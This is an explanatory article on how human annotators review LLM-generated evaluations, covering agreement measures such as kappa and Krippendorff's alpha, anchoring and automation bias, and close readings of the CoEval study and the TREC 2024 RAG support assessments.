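# How human annotators review machine evaluations: when they correct, question or accept a language model's judgement

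## What it means to review a machine's evaluation, and how the effect is measured

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can evaluate text as well as write it. Given a text and some criteria, it returns a score or a label, often with a written reason. A model used this way is called an LLM evaluator or LLM judge. Researchers and companies use LLM evaluators to grade chatbot answers, check translations and sort comments, and in many of these projects a person reviews the model's result before it counts. How much human judgement the review adds depends on what the person does after seeing that result, and several experiments have recorded how people respond.

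### The workflow

A shop wants to know how well its chatbot answers questions about refunds. An LLM evaluator reads one answer and gives it 4 out of 5, with the reason "correct and polite, but does not mention the 30-day limit". That score and its reason are the draft evaluation. A human annotator, the reviewer, sees the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the draft together, and can approve the 4 or change it. She might change it to a 2 because she thinks the missing deadline will cost some customer a refund. The shop records the result as checked by a human whether she approves the score or changes it.

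She never had to come up with a score of her own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same feature in public-sector software, in which the system shows its assessment and an official validates or modifies it without stating an independent judgement.

Teams work this way partly to save money and time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study in which an LLM evaluator cut evaluation time by 96% relative to human experts. Models are also often cheaper than hired annotators, and they can spare people from reading toxic material, as Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, point out. (A reviewer who really reads every item gives back some of both savings.)

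People review a model's evaluations because few trust the model alone. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls it circular to let one LLM grade another's output. If the two share training data and tendencies, a high score may mean only that the answer sounds like something an LLM would write. Adding a human reviewer is a common remedy, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) takes its title from it.

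One alternative is to have people grade before they see any draft. Dietz considers this safe but hard on the annotators, who must reduce a long answer to one number and who get tired and shift their standards as they go. In her own prototype, people list the information a good answer needs, and the LLM only searches for it. She reports no experiment with users, so the approach remains a proposal.

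### Counting agreement

Suppose two annotators, working alone, sort the same 100 chatbot answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Each calls 50 of them acceptable. They give the same label to 80 answers (40 acceptable, 40 unacceptable) and differ on 20. Percentage agreement, or observed agreement, is just the share of items with matching labels:

$$A_o = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8$$

That looks good until one asks how often two people would match by guessing. Each annotator uses each label half the time, so chance alone gives $A_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

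$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) discusses a dataset in which 95% of the items are in one category. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

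Kappa in this form handles two annotators and treats all disagreements alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha drops both restrictions:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between values that different annotators gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the values were unrelated to the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two values. For labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, a common choice is the squared difference, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 1, and the distance between 1 and 5 is 16. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

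The choice of distance changes the value of alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a table in which four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5. Alpha for this table is 0.743 if one treats the numbers as category names and 0.849 if one treats them as quantities. By convention, many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, though Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

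All of this assumes that the annotators worked independently. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, regard labels from annotators who consulted each other as unusable for measuring whether other people could reproduce the result. Two reviewers who see the same draft have both consulted the model, even if they never consult each other. If, in the earlier example of 100 answers, both reviewers approve the same 50 drafts unread and judge the other 50 about as well as before, they match on all of the unread ones and on 40 of the rest. Agreement is then 90%, and kappa rises from 0.6 to 0.8 (if the two labels stay equally common), although neither reviewer has judged any answer better. Agreement usually rises under machine assistance, and neither kappa nor alpha can separate this kind of rise from a real improvement.

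### Noise and subjectivity

A kappa of 0.6 also doesn't show why the annotators differed on those 20 answers. One cause may be noise, a difference that comes from a slip, inattention or chance, and that the same annotator would not repeat. For example, one of them may have skipped a sentence. Another may be subjectivity, a stable difference between people who understand the task but interpret the item or value things differently. Both annotators may have read everything, but one thinks a missing deadline is trivial while the other thinks it ruins the answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes much the same distinction, and recommends that researchers correct disagreement caused by noise and record disagreement caused by subjectivity.

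Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that legitimate disagreement, which they call human label variation, should be preserved for its own sake because it reflects the plurality of human values. Even if one rejects that argument, a single consensus label per example discards disagreement that isn't just error. An analysis they cite covered two datasets in which people had compared model answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Where one decision is unavoidable, they suggest following the practice of courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

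It is hard, though, to tell noise from subjectivity on a given item. A wide spread of labels can mean that a text is difficult to classify or, as Brown and colleagues note, that people hold different and equally legitimate views of it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by asking the annotators again. Four annotators first decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, each of them judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by it.

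For example, in one pair, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it as high as $5. One annotator had marked the second sentence as true, apparently misreading cents as dollars, but rejected that label on the second pass, as did all the other annotators.

Annotators did not reaffirm about one in nine of their own explanations. Removing these raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per sentence pair from about 1.8 to 1.5. Removing this noise therefore reduced the disagreement but left a good deal of it. The exact proportions will not carry over to ordinary data, because the researchers chose sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some annotators may also have been persuaded to withdraw explanations, since they all read the others' explanations before judging their own.

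Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which kept only the explanations that most of the *other* annotators accepted, and agreement (alpha) rose to 0.69. Of the 153 explanations for "neither" that one or both filters removed, 92 had been rejected only by peers. Some of the extra agreement therefore came from outvoting annotators who had not changed their minds.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data with known true labels, the model outperformed traditional ways of combining labels.

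### What a draft can do to a reviewer

Research on how people review machine evaluations borrows the terms "anchoring" and "automation bias" from older work. Anchoring, an idea that goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, means that the first value people see influences the value they then give, because they start from it and adjust. Automation bias, a term from research on fields such as aviation, healthcare and the military, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Agudo and colleagues cite a study in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly flagged drugs as inappropriate for the patient.

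Anchoring and automation bias can occur separately. Suppose the reviewer at the shop would have given the refund answer a 2 if she had worked alone. If she reads everything, distrusts the model's 4 and settles on a 3, that is anchoring, even though she was careful. If she clicks "approve" without opening the answer, that is automation bias. Deference is the wider term for keeping or moving to the model's judgement when one would have judged differently alone. It can be sensible, because the model's judgement may point to something the reviewer overlooked. It becomes over-reliance when the model's judgement is wrong and she would have got the item right by herself.

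Agudo and colleagues measured this kind of pull in two experiments on judging guilt. Participants read witness testimony about a crime and received an assessment from a pretend AI system, some before and some after giving their own judgement. In the second experiment, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI assessment to guilt, people who saw the assessment first gave an average rating of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for those who judged first. Seeing the wrong assessment first raised the average by about ten points, but both averages were on the innocent side of the scale.

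### Why an edit rate says little

How often reviewers change the draft is the easiest thing to record, but it is close to useless by itself. A reviewer may leave a draft unedited after checking it thoroughly and finding it right, or may leave a wrong draft unedited without having looked at it.

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, and that only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. These figures could mean that officials rubber-stamp the ratings, but they don't show how many of the accepted ratings were wrong, because the second figure covers only the high-risk ratings.

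A high edit rate can also mislead, because an edit is not always a correction. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people each judged three cases, and in the last one the AI assessment contradicted the testimony. Only 25 people accepted the assessment, which gives an edit rate of 83% on a wrong draft. That rate fits badly with the essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, which describes the usual outcome in this research as "blind agreement". But only 58 of the 150 chose the verdict that the testimony supported. The other 67 moved away from the wrong answer only as far as "medium probability of guilt". Some of them would have hesitated anyway, since a third of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI assessment also missed the right verdict.

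### What to compare reviewers with

Researchers can interpret a reviewer's edit, or the lack of one, only if they know what the reviewer would have decided without the draft or what the right answer was.

An unassisted panel deals with the first of these. Other annotators judge the same kind of items without seeing a draft. Their spread shows how much people disagree without the machine, and their majority identifies the conflict cases, where the draft differs from what most people say alone and deference can be detected. The first experiment by Agudo and colleagues includes a similar comparison. On the misleading case, 66.2% of those who judged first got it right, against 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. On the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen the assessment got both right, against 35.1% of those who had not. A study that reported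 only one of these results would have missed either the harm or the benefit of drafts.

A reviewer who disagrees with a panel's majority may still be right, because the majority can be wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared crowdworkers' error marks with the researchers' own careful marks on 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text sounded confident. The researchers concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

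Researchers can get around this by planting a wrong score or verdict in the draft, so that they know the right answer in advance. Comparing reviewers who see these drafts with an unassisted group then measures over-reliance directly. Realistic errors are difficult to plant, however. Weber-Genzel and colleagues warn that artificial errors in datasets tend to be easy to spot, and a reviewer who catches a crude mistake may still miss the subtler ones that a model makes on its own. The share of planted errors also matters, because people who often see bad drafts will presumably stop trusting them. In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues made sure that the first case never contained an error, so that participants would gain some confidence in the system.

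The remaining option is a second independent judge, a person or another model that scores the same items without seeing the draft or the reviewer's decision. Where the draft and the reviewer differ, the researcher can check which one the second judge agrees with. A model judge may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the draft if the two had similar training, which is the circularity that worries Dietz. It also has to be kept blind, as a person would. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave LLM evaluators earlier scores purely as background, and the new scores shifted towards the old ones. On industry data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections that the models would otherwise have made and turned 10.18% of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

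## Reviewing ChatGPT's scores for answers and stories: the CoEval study

In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried the workflow from the refund example on several hundred real texts. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, scored answers and stories and gave reasons, and people checked what it had written. The four researchers posted a first version of the paper in October 2023, calling the procedure CoEval, short for collaborative evaluation, and later revised and retitled the paper. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, use the same name for an unrelated system that ranks language models.

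Li and colleagues conclude that reviewers mostly follow their own preferences and accept the model's evaluation when it is justified. Their data support this much better for some tasks than for others, and how well they do so depends partly on how one reads two definitions.

### How the review worked

The study used texts from existing datasets. ELI5 contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. ROCStories contains five-sentence stories about everyday events. Self-Instruct contains instructions for varied tasks, such as writing an email or planning a project. Some analyses also include GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren.

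Before scoring began, GPT-3.5 proposed a list of criteria for each task, and people edited the list. For ELI5, one of its lists had six entries. The editors deleted two as repetitions of "use simple language" and another because it required illustrations in a text-only task. They also added two criteria that the model had left out, one of them factual correctness. The final list had five criteria: comprehensibility, accuracy, coherence, engagement, and the use of examples and analogies.

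GPT-3.5 then drafted an evaluation of each text, one criterion at a time. Each draft had a conclusion (whether the text met the criterion), evidence from the text, and a score, usually from 1 to 5. After all the criteria, the model also gave an overall score. Reviewers could approve, delete or revise each part of a draft, or add something.

One of the ELI5 questions is how perfume is made. The answer being evaluated explains that people use alcohol to extract the smelly things in flowers and herbs, condense them, bottle them and spray them on girls and boys. GPT-3.5 concluded that the answer did not meet the criterion of simple language, because a five-year-old may not know a word like "condensed". It listed that word and the phrase about smelly things as evidence. It then added that the answer otherwise uses simple language, and gave it a 4.

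The reviewer approved the conclusion, replaced the phrase about smelly things with the word "alcohol" as evidence, and lowered the score to 3. The new evidence shows that the reviewer had read the answer. The lower score is a weaker sign of this, because the draft gave a 4 out of 5 despite a failed criterion, and a reviewer could notice that inconsistency without reading the answer. It's also unclear whether the reviewer would have given a 3 without seeing the 4, which may have acted as an anchor.

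Fifteen native English speakers from North America did this work, five for each task. All were advanced linguistics students who had passed a qualifying test. They were paid $35.50 an hour and spent about six minutes on each item, or roughly a minute per criterion. At that rate, 200 items cost about $710, which is consistent with the $700 that Li and colleagues give as the price of one evaluator. The texts are short, so a minute was usually enough to check a draft properly, although a reviewer could click through without checking and the average might not show it.

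The conditions also encouraged reviewers to check the drafts. In the guidelines, the researchers told them that the drafts came from ChatGPT and that the study was testing whether it could replace human evaluation. They asked reviewers to correct anything unreasonable or factually wrong, looked at the results every few batches and stayed in touch throughout. People who know they are testing a model and that someone is checking their work probably let fewer bad drafts through than people who approve scores as a routine part of their job.

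### How often reviewers changed the drafts

Reviewers changed the score more often on ELI5 than on the other two tasks:

| Share of drafts changed | ELI5 | ROCStories | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 29.34% | 14.13% | 14.94% |
| Conclusion | 18.84% | 5.35% | 8.51% |
| Evidence | 14.99% | 15.13% | 7.12% |

Li and colleagues take the 29.34% edit rate as a sign that people are needed to catch what the model misses. They may be right, but an edit rate alone isn't enough to show this.

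### Which errors they corrected

The study gives a better idea of this by comparing scores before and after review with scores from people who saw no draft. Five professional annotators gave these scores for ELI5, ROCStories and GSM8K. For Self-Instruct, the researchers used expert ratings already published by the dataset's makers. They compared the scores using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

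| Correlation of overall scores with unassisted people | ELI5 | ROCStories | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.407 | 0.282 | −0.016 |
| After human review | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.669 |

The maths problems are the clearest case of people correcting a model. GPT-3.5 rated practically every solution as correct on every criterion, whether or not it contained errors. Because these scores barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones, approving them unchanged would have left the correlation near zero. Nearly all of the 0.669 correlation must therefore come from the reviewers' changes.

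Review also raised the correlation between the model's scores for story length and those of unassisted people, from 0.118 to 0.800. For creativity, the correlation rose from 0.130 to only 0.388. A reviewer can count sentences or redo a sum, and two reviewers who do so will get the same result. There is no such check for creativity, so a reviewer who feels mildly uneasy about a score of 4 has little basis for changing it.

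Factual accuracy on ELI5 is more worrying. The correlation was 0.410 both before and after review, although Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, rose slightly, from 0.361 to 0.413. Accuracy is not a matter of taste, but a linguistics student may not know how perfume is made, and the draft includes a confident explanation of why the answer is fine. Reviewers seem to have corrected the errors they could verify from the text, and to have had much less effect where they needed outside knowledge. This is an inference from a handful of correlations, and the study did not test it directly.

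Reviewers changed more scores on ELI5 than on the other tasks, yet the correlation of the overall scores hardly moved.

A comparison of individual people gives a mixed picture too. Li and colleagues calculated the average correlation between pairs of evaluators:

| Average correlation between | ELI5 | ROCStories | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and an unassisted person | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
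| A reviewer and an unassisted person | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Two unassisted people | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The CoEval study argues that reviewers resemble unassisted people about as much as unassisted people resemble each other, and that the model's biases therefore had no significant influence on the reviewers. The figures for the stories fit this argument. For ELI5, the reviewers' 0.31 is about halfway between the model's 0.21 and the human 0.40, which looks more like a compromise. For Self-Instruct, unassisted people agreed with each other less than they agreed with the model, so there is hardly a common human standard for reviewers to stay close to.

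A correlation also wouldn't show whether the drafts raised reviewers' scores overall. If the drafts made every reviewer add one point to every score, the correlation with unassisted people's scores would stay the same. When GPT-3.5 worked criterion by criterion, it tended to give higher scores than people did, so a general upward shift is the most obvious bias for reviewers to pick up. One would have to compare average scores to find it.

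### Two groups of reviewers

The reviewers agreed moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.64 and 0.71, around the lower of the two conventional thresholds (0.67). In an analysis of 200 ELI5 answers, the five reviewers fell into two groups, one of three people and one of two, with alpha above 0.8 inside each group. The group of three agreed closely with the model's scores (alpha of about 0.754), while the group of two agreed with them much less (about 0.487).

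The high agreement in the group of three is ambiguous, since either careful checking or unread approval could have produced it.

The pair is more informative. Suppose that alpha uses squared differences and that the disagreement expected by chance is about the same in each comparison. An alpha of 0.487 then means that each of the two differed from the model by about 0.51 of the chance level. If their departures from the draft had been unrelated and had averaged out to zero, these amounts would add up. The two reviewers would differ from each other by about 1.03 of the chance level, and their alpha would be roughly zero:

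$$\alpha \approx 1 - (0.513 + 0.513) \approx -0.03$$

In fact it was above 0.8. The two must have changed many of the same scores in the same direction, for instance because both had a stricter idea of what a five-year-old understands. Random slips would not produce this pattern, so if the two did not confer, it is good evidence that reviewers still used some judgement of their own despite the drafts, and that this judgement differed between reviewers. Li and colleagues also consider the difference real, and attribute it to different ideas of which passages count as the best evidence.

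It also means that the average revision rate of 29.34% doesn't represent any particular annotator. A project that happened to hire only annotators like the group of three would have seen higher agreement and scores closer to the model's, and might have concluded that GPT-3.5 was a better evaluator.

Agreement can also rise because people take a second look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators answered a set of items and then went over them again. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.819 to 0.892 on a task with film ratings and from 0.685 to 0.731 on a question-answering task, and the answers also improved. A draft full of reasons encourages people to reread the text, so some of the agreement in CoEval may come from closer reading, which would be a benefit of the draft even if its scores were worthless. Separating the effect of rereading from the effect of the draft's scores would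 require a group of people who review their own first scores.

### The comparison panel and the four measures

To find out what reviewers did when the draft was probably wrong, Li and colleagues compared them with a panel of three people who judged 60 items unassisted. They treated the panel's majority vote as the truth and defined four measures of the reviewers' behaviour.

- **Correction** covers the conflict cases, where the model's evaluation differs from the panel's majority. It is the share in which reviewers changed the evaluation to match the majority.
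- **Scrutiny** covers the same conflict cases. It is the share in which reviewers scrutinised the model's evaluation. The definition doesn't require the result to match the majority.
- **Subjectivity** covers the items on which the panel's own scores were far apart. It is the share on which the reviewers disagreed with each other as well.
- **Outlier** covers items on which the panel had some disagreement but still a majority. It is the share on which all the reviewers agreed with that majority.

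The paper gives each result as a percentage together with the number of cases it covers, so one can work out the counts:

| Measure | ELI5 | ROCStories | Self-Instruct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 20 of 47 (42.55%) | 4 of 35 (11.43%) | 5 of 11 (45.45%) | 29 of 93 (31%) |
| Scrutiny | 26 of 47 (55.32%) | 5 of 35 (14.29%) | 5 of 11 (45.45%) | 36 of 93 (39%) |
| Subjectivity | 13 of 17 (76.47%) | 9 of 24 (37.50%) | 13 of 21 (61.90%) | 35 of 62 (56%) |
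| Outlier | 14 of 22 (63.64%) | 24 of 33 (72.73%) | 15 of 31 (48.39%) | 53 of 86 (62%) |

(There are 93 conflict cases, so either the panel judged 60 items for each task or one item can supply several cases.)

The counts are small, so percentages with two decimals overstate their precision. If we treat the cases as independent, the 95% confidence interval for scrutiny on Self-Instruct runs from 21% to 72%, which is too wide to be informative. The intervals for the other two tasks are 41% to 69% for ELI5 and 6% to 29% for the stories, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

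### How many conflicting drafts survived?

The definitions leave open whether correction is a part of scrutiny. Perhaps the 26 scrutinised drafts on ELI5 include the 20 that reviewers corrected, and the other six are drafts that they changed to something other than the majority's score. Or perhaps scrutiny covers only drafts that reviewers challenged without correcting them, in which case the two numbers add up to 46. The choice makes a large difference to how many conflicting drafts the reviewers left standing:

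| Conflicting drafts left standing | ELI5 | ROCStories | Self-Instruct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If scrutiny includes correction | 21 of 47 | 30 of 35 | 6 of 11 | 57 of 93 (61%) |
| If the two are separate | 1 of 47 | 26 of 35 | 1 of 11 | 28 of 93 (30%) |

So reviewers accepted either most of the drafts that the panel would have rejected or fewer than a third of them.

Scrutiny more likely includes correction. Li and colleagues cite the 55.32% for ELI5 to argue that reviewers revise evaluations they disagree with. If the two measures were separate, they could have cited 46 of 47, or 98%, which would have supported their argument far better. It would also be odd for reviewers to overturn 46 of 47 drafts when some of them presumably agreed with the model. Scrutiny is at least as high as correction on all three tasks, which fits this reading, though three tasks are not much of a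 test.

Li and colleagues state that all their resources are available in a public code repository. Settling the question requires a record of each draft, what each reviewer did with it, and the panel's scores for the same item. The record would also have to show how Li and colleagues combined several reviewers' decisions into one count, because an item whose score was changed by two of five people could be counted as either changed or unchanged.

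### Did reviewers follow their own preferences?

Li and colleagues cite the 55.32% for scrutiny on ELI5 and the 61.90% for subjectivity on Self-Instruct as evidence that reviewers mostly follow their own preferences. The results for stories don't fit this claim, since reviewers scrutinised only 5 of 35 conflicting drafts and disagreed with each other on only 9 of the 24 items that had split the panel.

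The 14.29% for scrutiny on the stories is also almost the same as the 14.13% of all story scores that reviewers changed. If both figures count the same kind of change, reviewers were about as likely to change a draft that the panel disagreed with as any other draft. On ELI5 they were nearly twice as likely to change a draft that the panel disagreed with (55% against 29%), and on Self-Instruct about three times as likely.

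This is hard to reconcile with the correlations, which show that review brought the story scores closer to those of unassisted people. Reviewers may have corrected the few draft scores that were badly off and left those that were off by a point. Each conflict case counts the same whatever the size of the error, but large errors affect a correlation much more than small ones. Averaging may also have helped, because the combined score of several reviewers is usually steadier than the score of one model.

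A bigger difficulty is that the reviewers never scored the items without a draft, so their own preferences are unknown. The conflicting drafts contradicted the majority vote of three other people, although the paper describes them as contradicting the reviewers' "own judgments". A reviewer who keeps such a draft may have agreed with the model from the start.

If two of three panel members gave a different score from the model's, at most one in three gave the same score. As a rough estimate, then, up to a third of reviewers might keep the draft without being influenced by it. When opinion on an item is evenly divided, the panel's majority depends on who happens to be in it, and about half of the reviewers might agree with the model's score anyway.

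On the stories, reviewers kept 86% of the conflicting drafts, or 74% if correction and scrutiny are separate categories. Both figures are well above half, so the drafts probably influenced the reviewers in the model's favour, unless linguistics students have a different taste in stories from the people on the panel. On ELI5, reviewers kept 45% if scrutiny includes correction. They may have deferred to GPT-3.5 or partly agreed with it already, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

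Taking the majority as the truth causes a further problem, because a disagreement between the model and the panel is a sign that either could be wrong. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no label, each panel member is right 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The panel's majority is then right 89.6% of the time. But in the cases where the model and the majority differ, the chance that the model is the one that's right is

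$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.104}{0.7 \times 0.104 + 0.3 \times 0.896} \approx 0.21$$

If panel members are right only 70% of the time, this rises to 39%. These accuracies are invented, but for any plausible values, some of the drafts that reviewers left unchanged were correct, and some of their changes replaced a right score with a wrong one. A criterion such as creativity probably has no right score.

Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging guilt avoided much of this by having some participants give their own verdict before they saw the machine's. The same step in CoEval would have shown how many reviewers changed their scores, in which direction and by how much. It would have cost more, and scoring everything in advance might have made reviewers less willing to change their minds than in ordinary use.

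### Did the model's reasons persuade them?

Li and colleagues also conclude that reviewers agree with the model when its evaluation is justified and reasonable. They base this on the outlier measure. On 53 of the 86 items where the panel had disagreed but still reached a majority, all the reviewers sided with that majority. Li and colleagues found this surprising and interpreted it as a willingness to go along with a well-founded evaluation.

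Something probably drew the reviewers toward the same answers. If five people each independently side with the majority 80% of the time, all five will agree on about 33% of items. For all five to agree on 62% of items, each would have to side with the majority about 91% of the time. That is a high rate for items on which one of three unassisted people had disagreed with the other two, though it's possible if most of those disagreements came from careless mistakes.

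However, the measure's definition includes neither the model's score nor its reasons. If the draft matched the majority on these items, the reviewers may have followed the reasons or the score, or ignored both and got the item right themselves. If the draft did not match the majority, the reviewers overruled it rather than deferring to it.

On ELI5, reviewers changed 29.34% of ChatGPT's scores but only 14.99% of the evidence it gave for them. If each score came with one piece of evidence, reviewers accepted the evidence but still changed the score in at least 14% of the drafts, or about one in seven. This suggests that giving reasons has a limited effect on whether reviewers accept a score. It may still have some effect, and records linking the two decisions would show whether reviewers kept scores more often when they approved the evidence.

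Even such a link would not prove that good reasons lead annotators to defer to the model, because a model that gives a sound reason is also more likely to have given a sound score. Testing for causation requires showing people the same score with different reasons or with none, as some fact-checking experiments have done.

### From "do not inhibit" to "may inhibit"

In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues wrote that model evaluations "do not inhibit human judgment". In the revision, they warn that these draft evaluations may inhibit some subjectivity. But in the revised abstract, they present much the same effect as an advantage, writing that a draft reduces "the impact of human subjectivity" and leads to "more objective evaluation".

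These statements are compatible if the subjectivity is only noise, which a draft can reduce without affecting human judgement. But an annotator's stable views of what makes a story creative or an explanation engaging are part of that judgement, so a draft that inhibits those views also inhibits judgement.

The subjectivity measure comes closest to testing this. The panel, who scored without seeing a draft, disagreed widely on 62 items. The reviewers, who had seen one, also disagreed on 35 of these but agreed on the other 27. Of those 27 items, 15 were stories, 8 came from Self-Instruct and 4 came from ELI5. The effect was therefore strongest on stories, where differences of taste are most to be expected and where reviewers also most often left conflicting drafts unchanged.

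Some of the 27 disagreements would have disappeared even without drafts, because a new group of unassisted people would not have split on exactly the same items. Running a second unassisted panel would show how many. For the rest, researchers could ask the original panel members whether they still stood by their scores, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with their annotators. If the members withdrew their scores, the drafts had helped the reviewers avoid similar mistakes. If not, the reviewers' agreement had hidden a difference of opinion.

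## Checking whether citations support an answer: assessors at TREC 2024

For the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST runs to compare search systems, trained assessors made about 11,000 checks of whether an article supported a sentence that cited it. They saw a language model's label before some of the checks but not the others. This is far more data than CoEval's 93 conflict cases. A reviewer who keeps a generous score for a story's creativity may just like the story, but whether an article supports a sentence is easier to check and usually has a better and a worse answer.

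### The task

Many chatbots look for documents before they answer and then cite them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. They chose one of three labels:

- **Full support**: the passage supports everything in the sentence.
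- **Partial support**: the passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it.
- **No support**: the passage is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence.

The answers came from 45 entries by research groups and covered 36 topics taken from Bing searches. One topic was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. A sentence in one answer said she became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes someone who calls her "way less naive" after a breakup, which covers at most half of the claim. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, labelled this partial support, while the assessor labelled it no support.

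The assessors made 6,742 judgements from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14 topics they made 4,165 judgements, and for each one they could see GPT-4o's label and keep or change it. GPT-4o labelled the items in both conditions, so its labels can be compared with those of assessors who saw them and assessors who did not.

The draft judgement shown to the TREC assessors was just one of three labels, such as "partial support", whereas GPT-3.5 had given CoEval's reviewers reasons and evidence. If the TREC assessors' judgements moved closer to the model's, it can't have been because of its arguments, since they saw none.

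### Where the agreement rose

Assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time from scratch and 72% of the time with the draft. The conference version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), breaks these figures down by pairs of labels. From that breakdown one can calculate Cohen's kappa, which rises from about 0.33 to 0.57. One can also see which disagreements became rarer:

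| Labels of the assessor and GPT-4o | From scratch | With draft |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One partial, one none | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| One partial, one full | 18.7% | 10.1% |
| One full, one none | 7.4% | 7.6% |

The entire rise in agreement came from fewer disagreements involving partial support. Disagreements where one label was "full" and the other "none" were as common as before. In most of these, GPT-4o had chosen full support and the assessor no support (5.9% of all items from scratch, 6.3% with the draft).

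The change is largest where GPT-4o's label was "partial support". Assessors who could not see that label chose the same one in 33% of cases, compared with 59% for those who could. Agreement rose from 66% to 76% for full support and from 76% to 84% for no support.

Thakur and colleagues take this to mean that assessors went along with GPT-4o unless it had made a mistake. That may be so, but the figures also fit a less flattering account. Suppose an assessor overlooks the crucial line of a passage and is about to choose "no support". A draft that reads "full support" gives her a strong reason to look again, so if drafts mainly helped people catch their own oversights, the flat contradictions should have become rarer as well. An assessor who is hesitating between "partial" and "none" is in a different position. She can adopt the model's choice without finding anything new in the passage. The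 pattern therefore looks more like people borrowing the model's idea of where partial support begins and ends than like people correcting slips. (The flat contradictions that remained could still be mostly cases where GPT-4o was plainly wrong, and rereading would not have removed those.)

The assessors did not take over the model's generosity, however:

| Share of labels | Assessors, from scratch | GPT-4o, same items | Assessors, with draft | GPT-4o, same items |
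|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 19.0% |

When assessors labelled from scratch, they used "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did, and with the draft they still used it about 1.6 times as often. They lowered 72% of the draft labels they changed. The share was nearly the same without a draft, where the assessor's label was the lower one in 70% of disagreements.

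TREC scores full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. On this scale, the average gap between GPT-4o and the assessors was 0.11 when the assessors worked from scratch and 0.09 when they had the draft. Agreement on individual labels rose a lot, but the difference in overall strictness shrank by only about a fifth, so average scores alone would have shown little effect from the drafts.

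### Two sets of topics

No item was judged both with and without a draft. The 14 topics with drafts may have been easier, which would have made agreement higher even without the drafts.

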